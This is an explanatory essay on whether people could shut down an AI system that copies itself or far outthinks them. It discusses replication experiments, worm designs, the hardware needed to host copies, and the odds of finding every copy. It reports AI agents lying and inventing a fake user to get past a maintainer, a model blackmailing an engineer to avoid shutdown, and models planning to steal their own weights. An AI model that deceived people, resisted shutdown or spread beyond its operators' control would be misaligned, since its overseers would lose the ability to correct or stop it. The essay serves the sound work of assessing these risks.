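# Why people might be unable to shut down an AI system that has copied itself or is much smarter than they are

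## The claim and what it assumes

An AI model is a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them to any machine with enough room. If a model is running in forty buildings on four continents, shutting it down in one building leaves it running in the others. Some researchers conclude that people might be unable to shut down an AI system that had spread this way. Several of them also think the number of copies matters little, because a system much smarter than its operators would get around whatever they tried, partly by means nobody had thought of.

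The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson once said in public that an unruly AI was nothing to fear because its owner could unplug it or shoot it. He recalled this while closing the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate* (2018), two days after he had changed his mind. To judge whether he was right to change it, it helps to specify exactly what people would have to unplug.

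### What there is to switch off

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training produces. They determine how the model behaves and are stored in files like any other data. Inference means running a trained model to get outputs. Most large models run on GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To act over many steps, it needs an agent harness, which is software that lets it use tools such as a web browser and passes the results back to it.

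Here, a copy means a full set of a model's parameters on some machine. A copy is running if the machine is using it for inference and dormant if the machine only stores it. A dormant copy does nothing, but someone could start it years later. Shutdown therefore means ending every running copy and preventing anyone or anything from restarting the dormant ones. That is a far stricter standard than turning off a server. Nobody could realistically meet it even now for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, though nobody has yet had a strong reason to try.

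Self-replication is when a model sets up a running copy of itself, or of another model, on another machine without human help. A rogue system is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it.

### Two arguments

People who doubt that shutdown would work tend to run two arguments together. They rest on different premises and can fail separately. Argument A is about many copies:

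1. The system gets copies of itself onto machines that its operators do not control.
2. Those machines are good enough to run it.
3. People cannot find all the copies, or cannot disable all the ones they find.
4. So the system survives, and can spread again.

Nothing here requires the system to be cleverer than people. It need not even make the first move, because a thief could carry the files out. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the leading developers' security is too weak to prevent that. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. They had enough access to extract most of the companies' work on algorithms. (Algorithms are not parameters,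 but the example does not inspire confidence.)

The third premise depends on the word "all", because finding every copy can be much harder than finding any one of them. Suppose searchers have a 99% chance of finding any given copy, and that each search succeeds or fails independently of the others. With 100 copies, the chance of finding every one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. With 1,000 copies it is about 1 in 23,000. But assuming independence favors the system's survival. Copies of one model consist of the same files, need similar hardware and behave alike, so a method that exposes one will tend to expose many. A single surviving copy also may not matter much, since a dormant copy on a forgotten disk harms nobody until something restarts it. It is much easier to show that some copy would survive than that enough would survive to be dangerous.

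Argument B is about a much smarter opponent:

1. The system is far better than people at planning, prediction and discovery.
2. It has a reason to avoid shutdown, so it works out in advance what people would do to stop it.
3. Ways around those countermeasures exist, including some that no person has imagined and so no person has blocked.
4. The system finds one and uses it before people act.
5. So control fails, even if the system has no copy outside its operators' own building.

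This argument changed Tyson's mind. He had heard a guest on Sam Harris's podcast say that an AI confined to a box "gets out of the box every time", and he explained it to the audience with chimpanzees. In his example, the chimps suspect a trap in a room and agree to stay out. A person then throws in a banana, which the chimps hadn't planned for because none of them had imagined it, and they go in.

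It is a good illustration, but it assumes the third premise, that an unblocked route exists. If there is no such route, even a very intelligent machine can't find one. John Giannandrea, who then led Google's search and AI teams, objected at the same debate that the machine should be compared with billions of people who talk to each other and cooperate, and who together are far more powerful than a single artificial general intelligence. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, answered that speech is a narrow channel for sharing thoughts, and that connected computers can exchange vastly more. I. J. Good's early definition of such a machine, quoted below, compares it with "any man", but to meet Giannandrea's objection it has to beat organisations too.

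### What makes anything hard to stop

Banks, epidemics and computer networks can also be hard to shut down, for reasons that do not all fit under A or B. Six properties matter most in making something hard to shut down.

| Property | Why it obstructs shutdown | Familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | It gains power faster than people can react | A flash flood |
| Concealment | People miss its power, or its harmful direction, until late | A cancer without symptoms |
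| Redundancy | No single failure stops it | A website served from several data centres |
| Dependence | Stopping it damages things people value | A bank that is too big to fail |
| Defence | It can fight back, or deter people from trying | A nuclear-armed state |
| Expansion | It spreads faster than people remove it | An invasive species |

Argument A depends mainly on redundancy and expansion. Engineers already build redundancy into commercial systems and plan for somebody pulling out a power cable. Speed, concealment and defence matter most for Argument B, though a system of ordinary ability could have some of each.

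Apart from both arguments, people may fail to shut down an AI system because they depend on it, even if it isn't hostile. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of halting the development of superintelligence, put this reason first in *Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that today's strongest models run in corporate data centres and that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. Affection can have the same effect as money. Helen Greiner, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, told the 2018 audience about Marines who brought in a wrecked bomb-disposal robot named Scooby-Doo and refused a new one because they wanted that one repaired.

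### Where the idea comes from

Discussion of the power switch goes back to Turing (1951), who considered in *Can digital computers think?*, a BBC radio talk, what would happen if machines came to think better than people. He said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He did not say whether the switch would keep working. He was less reassuring in another text from the same year, where he expected machines to outstrip human powers before long and, at some stage, "to take control" (included in a timeline of early ideas in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

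Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Later writers often leave out that condition, according to an article on Gizmodo. The condition is odd because people would have to rely on the machine to tell them how to control it.

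Steve Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* added a motive by arguing that advanced systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then made this part of a general theory. *No, no, no. What if we're not doomed that way?* (2019), a critical review, calls the book the seminal text for people worried about AI and notes that Bostrom cared less about any one source of runaway intelligence than about what all such sources would have in common.

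The comparison with distributed networks is more recent. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has written about AI control for many years, made it on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. *Top 10 Most compelling arguments against Superintelligent AI*, a blog post by shanzson about the interview, quotes his challenge: "Turn off Bitcoin network. Go ahead, I'll wait". Yampolskiy then made both Argument A and Argument B, saying that AI systems could make many copies of themselves, are smarter than people, and could turn people off first.

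Bitcoin's survival is weaker evidence than it seems that people couldn't shut down a rogue AI system. Bitcoin keeps going because many people choose to run its software on their own machines, some earn money from it, and most have no need to hide. A rogue system would have to win similar support or stay hidden without it. Even shanzson, who finds the comparison compelling, concedes in the comments that people might be able to stop a system that had spread over such a network if it fell short of superintelligence, depending on who ran the machines.

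Yudkowsky and Soares also combine the two arguments, but rely mainly on B. They argue that a smarter-than-human system would conceal its plans until it could escape, and that operators might notice only once it had code running elsewhere. By then it might be running in a rogue state's data centre, or as smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers. They add that companies have already seen models plan to steal their own weights, and have each time dismissed the incident for reasons such as the test's artificial set-up. Those reasons may well have been correct, but Yudkowsky and Soares object that companies could use the same reasons to dismiss a real threat.

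In November 2026, the Hinton Lectures in Toronto brought this worry to a larger public. Their host, Geoffrey Hinton, won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his remark that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He compared controlling a smarter AI to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said the real gap could be much greater.

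Christiano, who gave the lectures, said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) recorded his definition of a takeover in *Driverless*. AI systems pursue their own goals and are in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano's definition therefore includes the failure of shutdown. The US military is hard to stop because it is strong and well defended and many people want it to continue, not because it is hidden or can think of things nobody else could, so a takeover of this kind could happen in plain sight.

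Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview he gave as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026) that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. He knows the field very well, but these judgements aren't based on a calculation that an outsider could check. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that Hinton estimates a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and warns that such numbers are "all just gut feelings".

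### Why a system would resist being switched off

The usual answer is that most goals are easier to reach by continuing to run, so a system that picks its actions by their effect on a goal has some reason to keep running, whatever the goal is. The system does not need to fear death. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, made the underlying point that machines can be dangerous without emotions at the 2018 debate, when a child asked whether machines with emotions might turn on people. He said that a heat-seeking missile has no emotions, but nobody would want one chasing them.

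The reasoning holds when disabling the off switch raises the system's chance of finishing its task. Let *s* be that chance if the system keeps running, and *q* the chance that people switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds with probability (1 − *q*)*s*. If it disables the switch, it succeeds with probability *s* − *c*, where *c* is how much the attempt itself lowers its chance of success. Disabling the switch is the better choice when *qs* is greater than *c*. If *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, for example, *c* must be less than 0.18.

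By the same inequality, a system would not resist if *q* is close to zero, as it is when the task is short, or if *c* is large, as it is when people would probably catch the attempt and retrain the system. The calculation changes if the system's goals include letting people switch it off. Researchers call this property corrigibility and do not yet know how to guarantee it. The inequality also assumes that the system chooses actions by calculating their effect on a goal. Present models do something looser, following habits they learned from human writing and from whatever training rewarded.

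Even so, some models in experiments have acted to avoid shutdown, and Hinton often cites one that tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to turn it off. In Toronto, Christiano described a related incident from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. An agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on a public software site in order to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer got in its way, it lied about what it had done and invented a second user to vouch for it. Christiano's account doesn't mention any threat to switch the agent off, so the incident isn't evidence of self-preservation. But it does show a current system treating a person as an obstacle to an assigned task, and the argument about shutdown assumes little more than that behavior and a person who is in a position to switch the system off.

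The system doesn't strictly need a motive of its own either. Wellman thought in 2018 that the danger lay with whoever programs and controls a system, and that machines would not suddenly decide to get rid of people. If he was right, Argument A is unaffected, because a person can tell a system to copy itself.

### Three levels of ability

Much confusion about shutdown comes from taking evidence about one kind of system and applying it to another. Three cases need to stay apart.

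The first is today's systems, as of December 2026. They are already strong in some areas. Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in about a month. But as of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous self-replication in its tests. A model that never copies itself unprompted may still be able to do it on request, and the finding is a year old in a field that changes quickly.

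The next case is a moderately capable rogue system, which is about as good as skilled people at breaking into computers, earning money and persuading others, and makes mistakes as they do. It can do nothing that a competent, well-funded human group couldn't, but it can outnumber such a group by running many copies of itself. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely can do, and no more. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so anyone who could afford to create one could afford to run a great many copies. The essay concludes that AIs of merely human ability might come to outnumber people and command more resources, and would then have the advantage if they acted together. Argument A matters most for this kind of system, because it cannot count on outwitting everyone, and its survival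 therefore depends on how many copies it can keep running and how well people search for them.

The last case is a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human, or any organised group of humans, at nearly all mental tasks. Christiano sees perhaps a one-in-three chance of one within a year if development does not slow, and thinks people might have very little chance of controlling it even if all its training took place inside a data centre. The number of copies may hardly matter in this case, and the claim depends entirely on Argument B. Nobody has observed such a system, so the evidence has to come from contests between unequal opponents, the behaviour of weaker models, and what is physically possible.

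## How a model is copied and what each copy needs to run

The first two premises of Argument A are that copies get onto outside machines and that they can run there. Whether these premises hold depends mostly on how big the model's files are.

### Files and memory

The size of a model's files is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes that store each one, usually two, one or half a byte. Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 122 billion parameters, so at one byte each its files should total about 122 gigabytes (GB). Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) reported using a set of about 119 GB in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. A connection that carries one gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second would send that set in about 16 minutes. A home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second would need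 about 13 hours.

The largest open-weight models are much bigger. Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026), has about 1.1 trillion.

Storing a model's files takes only disk space, but to run the model at a useful speed, its parameters should fit in GPU memory. The model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the machine has to read the parameters again for each token, which is slow from disk or ordinary computer memory. Nvidia's A100 and H100, two widely used data-centre GPUs, hold up to 80 GB each.

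| Model | Parameters | Size at one byte each | Time to send at 1 gigabit per second | 80 GB GPUs needed to hold it | The same at half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 122 billion | 122 GB | 16 minutes | 2 | 1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 2.4 hours | 14 | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 6.2 hours | 35 | 18 |

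These GPU counts are minimums, because a running model also needs memory for intermediate results about the text it is working on. It needs more of this memory when the text is longer or more tasks are under way. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, ran the same model on GPUs with 80 GB and with 96 GB of memory. The extra 16 GB roughly doubled the number of requests one copy could handle at once, from about three to about six.

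The last column of the table shows the effect of storing the model's parameters less precisely, which engineers call quantization. Halving the bytes per parameter halves the file size, the sending time and the memory needed. Rounding every parameter usually makes the model's answers slightly worse, and rounding too far makes them much worse. Quantization can let a copy run on hardware with too little memory for the full-precision model, and Guan and colleagues used a quantized model so that it would fit on one GPU.

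Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. Qwen3.5-122B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion, and Ergo uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion. This makes them faster but not much easier to host, because the next token may need different parameters, so the machine has to keep all of them available.

This hardware is widely available. Air and colleagues put the price of renting two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, and one A100, which is enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, at $1 to $2 an hour.

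### Who does the copying

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model cannot normally read its own parameters. To copy itself, it therefore needs an agent harness that can find the parameter files and transfer them. The new machine also needs software to run the model, and a copy of the harness if the new copy is to act. Both are small and mostly free to download. The new copy has the same parameters as the old one, but it has no information about what the old one was doing unless a person or the harness transfers the records.

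An agent can copy its own parameters only if it can reach them. When a customer uses a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, the harness may run on the customer's computer, but the parameters stay on servers that the developer controls. Such an agent could break into every machine on the customer's network and still not find its parameters.

*Self-Replicating Language Models* explores a way around this, in which the model writes the code and training material for a successor and has a computer train it. The basic tests used tiny models, with between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters. To match its parent's abilities, a successor would have to learn everything its parent knew, which for a leading model would take a vast amount of training. Copying the files takes far less computing, for any person or machine with access to them.

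### Many whole copies, or one copy in pieces

People use the word "distributed" for two arrangements. In one, the system has many whole copies, each on its own machine or on a few machines side by side. In the other, it has a single copy whose parameters are spread over many machines, none of which could run the model alone. If one whole copy stops, the others keep running at full speed. A split copy needs all its pieces and fast links between them.

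The reason is the order in which a model works. A large model consists of dozens of layers, which process each token in turn. To split it, engineers usually give each machine a run of consecutive layers. The first machine does its part and sends the result to the second, and so on down the line until the last machine produces a token. Only then can the first machine start on the next token, because each token depends on the ones before it. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, write the time for one round as a sum over the machines:

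*t* = Σ (*c* + *λ* + *Bd*/*b*)

Here *c* is a machine's computing time, *λ* is the network delay to the next machine, *B* is the number of requests the machines handle together, *d* is the amount of data per request, and *b* is the bandwidth, or how much data the link carries per second. With eight hops of 50 milliseconds each, the delays alone add 0.4 seconds to each token, so the model cannot produce more than 2.5 tokens per second for a given task, however fast the GPUs are. At that rate, a job of 100,000 tokens, which is not unusual for an agent, would take at least 11 hours. At 50 tokens per second it would take about half an hour.

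Home connections usually have enough bandwidth for several machines to run a model together on a single task. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, each machine passed on 416 kilobytes per round for 32 requests, or 13 kilobytes per request. Even a 20-megabit link carries 13 kilobytes in about 5 milliseconds. Bandwidth becomes the bottleneck when the machines handle many requests at once, since the full 416 kilobytes would take about 170 milliseconds. Delay is harder to fix, because software can't shorten the roughly 50 milliseconds that light in optical fibre needs to cover 10,000 kilometres.

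Experimental results match the arithmetic fairly well. Petals, an early system that ran models on volunteers' GPUs, reached about one token per second for each task with a 176-billion-parameter model, according to *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026). When Chen and colleagues split a 30-billion-parameter model over GPUs in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, network transfers took up 57% of the running time, compared with 18% in a single data centre.

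Engineers can reduce this problem by having each machine work on one group of requests while another is travelling between machines. Total output then falls much less than the speed of any one task. With connections limited to 20 megabits per second, Chen and colleagues' system produced 67 tokens per second across 32 requests, or about two per second for each. This would suit a rogue system with many small, separate jobs, but would work badly if the system had to react quickly or work through a long chain of steps.

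A small model can also predict several tokens ahead, and the large model can check them all in a single round. If the large model accepts three tokens per round on average, each round's delay is spread over three tokens. But the predictions are extra data to send, and Chen and colleagues found that when many requests shared a slow link, sending them could take more time than it saved. Their system switched the method off on slower connections.

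The simplest way to reduce delays is to use fewer machines, closer together. In *Parallax*, Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a scheduler for volunteers' GPUs that keeps each copy of a model within one region and favors plans with few hops between machines. They reason that an additional hop slows the model more than the additional hardware speeds it up, while an additional copy lets the system serve more requests. A rogue system would face the same delays as people who run models on scattered computers for legitimate reasons, so it would probably also prefer several compact copies to one spread around the world.

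A split copy is also fragile. If it needs 44 machines and each is independently available 99% of the time, all of them are available together only about 64% of the time. Spare machines holding the same layers help, and Tong and colleagues' system can route around a busy or missing machine, but spares require hosting more than one copy's worth of parameters. The chance of finding every one of many whole copies shrinks in the same way as their number grows, but here the effect helps people trying to shut the system down, because they need to remove only enough machines to leave part of the model missing.

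### Can scattered computers host a leading model?

A common objection to Argument A is that a rogue system that left its data centre could run only in another large one, where people could find it and shut it down.

Kimi K3, for example, takes up 1,400 GB at half a byte per parameter. A top gaming GPU such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so the parameters alone would fill 44 of them. If those GPUs were in 44 different homes, with a 50-millisecond delay between each home and the next, the model would take more than two seconds to produce each token. The objection is right about this arrangement, because a network of hijacked home computers could not run a model of this size fast enough for it to be much of an opponent.

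But one or two servers are enough to run a leading model. Nvidia's more recent data-centre GPUs have at least 192 GB of memory each, and manufacturers commonly put eight in one server, for a total of at least 1,536 GB. That is just enough to hold Kimi K3 at half a byte per parameter, with a little room left for working memory. Two such servers in the same rack would leave plenty of room. These servers are expensive and much rarer than home computers, but many companies and universities have some, and anyone with money can rent them.

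Smaller models can run on many more machines. Guan and colleagues estimate from Nvidia's revenue that it shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, most with at least 80 GB of memory. That may be somewhat high, because dividing the revenue they cite by the prices they cite gives 12 to 19 million, and some of the revenue came from other equipment. There are still millions of these GPUs, but most are in large, professionally run data centres, and the total doesn't show how many an intruder could reach.

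OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for them. The time open-weight models take to catch up gives an idea of how long that will matter. Raschka compared the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores on a general index of ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo was 177 days behind. Earlier models had similar gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gaps longer.

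The gap seems to be larger for breaking into computers, the skill that matters most for spreading. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A later AISI test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that on three simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

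For open-weight models, the first premise of Argument A is true from the day of release. The system does not need to escape, because its developer has already made the files available to everyone. AISI points out that a released model cannot be recalled and that users can remove its safeguards. If open-weight models remain about three months behind the best public models, a model as capable as the best public one of December 2026 will be available to download in early 2027.

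So the objection works against a single leading model split across many weak computers. If each copy runs whole on a good server, the objection only limits the number of possible hosts. It has little force against smaller models that are capable enough to spread, though experiments are needed to show whether any are.

### Copying on request

Early experiments tested the steps of self-copying separately. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covered obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's parameters, installing them on new machines and keeping them running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but it had ten tries at each task and needed only one success. If the tries were independent, a 7% success rate per try would have been enough to score above 50%. The same year, Pan and colleagues gave an agent running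 Qwen2.5-32B direct access to a second machine, and it set up a working copy there in 70% of attempts. Nobody had yet shown a model completing the whole process, including getting into the second machine.

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, who work at or with Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, California, ran more than 1,000 experiments in which an AI agent tried to copy a model from one machine to another. Each run began with a single prompt telling the agent to break into the second machine and install a working copy of the model and its harness there. No person helped after that. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

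| Model behind the agent | Parameters it copied | Successes in runs without a refusal | Rate | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 of 36 | 6% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 of 37 | 16% | 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 of 36 | 81% | 40 |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 47 | 0% | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 of 85 | 0% | 127 |
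| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 of 36 | 33% | 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% | 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0% | 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% | 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% | 59 |

The second column is important because the Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves. The researchers had put Qwen's files on the starting machine. For the most capable models, the experiment therefore measured skill at breaking into machines and installing software, but not at stealing the model's own parameters from its developer. The Qwen agents did copy their own parameters, so their results are the evidence of self-replication in the ordinary sense.

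Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring ability, particularly in open-weight models, whose users can train the refusals away. But it changes some of the success rates a lot. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and succeeded in 12 of the other 36, so its success rate was 33% excluding refusals and 15% including them. The samples are also small. With only 36 runs, GPT-5.4's true rate excluding refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, but the rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be luck.

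That rise came from the models getting better at finishing a tedious installation job without losing track, not from better hacking. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 runs, but it got the model's files across in only 8 and had a working copy in 2. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of 36 runs, got the files across in all 35, and had a working copy in 29. AI companies work hard on the ability to finish tedious jobs because paying customers want it, so it would be surprising if the improvement stopped there.

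In most successful runs, the agent sent the files directly from one machine to the other. In some, most often with Opus 4.6, it worked out on its own that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models.

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could make further copies. With Qwen3.5-122B, they saved each successful copy and used it as the starting point for new attempts on a different target. The success rate was 19% for the first generation, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. With only one attempt at each step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three. But a real system could try again. The later targets also had different weaknesses, so the falling rates don't necessarily mean the copies were getting worse.

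In one demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada with one prompt. The model copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers then stopped the chain. Each copy took 54 minutes on average, which is less time than most organisations take to respond to an intrusion. This was a single successful chain, so it shows that such copying is possible but not how often it would work.

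The targets were easy because each had one simple weakness and none of the defences that a company would normally have, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Each also had enough GPU memory and disk space for the model, which very few machines on the internet do. Air and colleagues acknowledge all this, and they think that finding suitable machines that are reachable and vulnerable would probably be the main obstacle in practice. One expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* compared the test environments to "soft jelly". In the same article, Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, says he thinks that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI".

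The results alone don't support Ladish's conclusion. The targets were easy, and the agents would have broken into well-defended machines much less often. But installing the copy afterward is largely the same job on any server with enough memory, and by early 2026 the best model could do it reliably.

The agents were also instructed to replicate, so the experiment measured whether models can replicate, not whether they would do so unprompted. Air and colleagues cite mixed evidence on that question. AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, with no spontaneous attempts. But Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given control of a computing cluster and a task that put them under pressure. People can also direct a model to replicate, and experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication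 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents than about models acting on their own.

### Spreading to machines that cannot run the model

A system that spread on its own would have few machines to spread to if it could use only those with large GPUs. In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, described a computer worm that avoids this limit. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and theirs chose its actions using an open-weight model small enough for one GPU. They released it 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines and let it run for seven days each time.

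On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and installed a working agent on 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations, with an average of about five. Only 44% of attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but different copies kept returning to the difficult machines until one got in. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

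Only 5 of the 33 machines counted as having GPUs. On the other 28, the worm installed just the harness, which is small and runs on almost anything. For each decision, the agent on each of these machines sent a request over the network to a machine running the model, then acted on the reply. A cheap internet-connected device could therefore serve as a base for attacks even though it could not hold the model's parameters.

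Most of the infected machines therefore did not hold a copy of the model. They relied on the machines running it for instructions, and would have received none if cut off from all of them. The worm could carry on after losing some of the machines running the model, but losing all of them would stop it. Guan and colleagues go too far when they write that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not neutralise the worm. Their reasoning is that the remaining machines would share out the work and could infect the cleaned ones again. The design leaves defenders with many more machines to clean, but the worm depends on a much smaller number of them.

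The main experiment did not really test this resilience. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so they pooled the GPUs outside the simulated network. Agents passed their requests back along the chain of infection to the first machine, which forwarded them to the pool. The entire worm in each run therefore depended on that first machine, and the figure of 20.4 measures how far the harness spread.

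In a separate test, Guan and colleagues gave the agent control of machines with real GPUs, and it got the model running there in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Launching an agent that relied on the shared pool worked in 30 of 32 attempts. Each half of the design has worked on its own, but nobody has shown the two working together over a whole network.

Like Palisade's test network, this one was easy to spread through. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other, and the network had no intrusion detection. The researchers also left out features that would help the worm hide. But the model was a fairly weak one from 2025. Much of the worm's ability came from its harness, which supplied technical information the model lacked and ready-made tools for the fiddly parts of installation. With published advisories to consult, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against weaknesses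 that had become public after the model's training ended. In earlier evaluations, small open-weight models had seemed too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind. Guan and colleagues think those evaluations mostly reflected poor harnesses, and their results make that plausible.

In October 2026, two researchers at Anthropic asked what could be done without GPU servers. They warned that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves onto ordinary internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), they split a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 cheap Android television boxes and got 0.39 tokens per second. In a test of copying, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. The simulated devices had no protection and were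 too small to run GLM-5.2, which directed the copying from a separate server.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, objected that nothing in the experiments had replicated itself, hacked anything or acted on its own initiative, and that the researchers had set up the tests to succeed. His point about self-replication is fair, because the model doing the work never moved. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) thought the threat was less novel than it seemed. The Anthropic researchers base their timing on a rough estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate.

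Even then, speed would be a problem. Suppose a worm needed 300 requests to the model for each new target, and each reply was 500 tokens long. A group of 15 television boxes producing 0.39 tokens per second would need about four and a half days per target just to generate the replies.

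## Finding and removing every copy

If copies of a model are running on machines its operators do not control, people have to find the copies and take them down. The third premise of Argument A is that people will fail to do this. Whether they fail depends largely on how similar the copies are and how quickly the copies multiply.

### How one copy can expose the rest

If a search has probability *p* of finding each copy, independently of the others, it finds all *N* copies with probability *p* to the power *N* and misses *N*(1 − *p*) of them on average. When *p* is 99% and there are 100 copies, the chance of finding them all is about 37%, and the search misses one on average. With 1,000 copies, it misses ten on average.

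A second search helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each search has a 99% chance of finding any given copy, two independent searches would find every one of 1,000 copies about 90% of the time. But the second search will often miss the same copies as the first, for the same reasons. A copy may be running on a computer owned by a company that nobody has asked to check, or in a country whose government won't cooperate.

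The result reverses, and a larger population becomes easier to expose, if catching one copy helps investigators find the others. Investigators who catch and study a piece of malicious software often extract a signature, a pattern in its files, traffic or behaviour that identifies other copies. Suppose one signature identifies every copy, and each copy has a 1% chance of being caught per week. With *N* copies, the chance that investigators catch at least one in a week is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is 63% for 100 copies and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

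Real cases lie between having to find each copy separately and finding them all with one signature. If investigators have a chance *s* of getting a signature that works on every copy, and otherwise find each of the *N* copies independently with probability *p*, their chance of finding them all is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *p*ᴺ. With *s* at 0.5, they have at least a 50% chance of finding every copy, even if the system has made a million. This assumes that the owner of every machine holding a copy scans it.

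### A race between copying and removal

The number of copies also changes during the search. Let each running copy make *b* new copies a day, and let people remove a fraction *d* of the running copies each day. Starting from *N*(0) copies, the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) e^((*b* − *d*)*t*)

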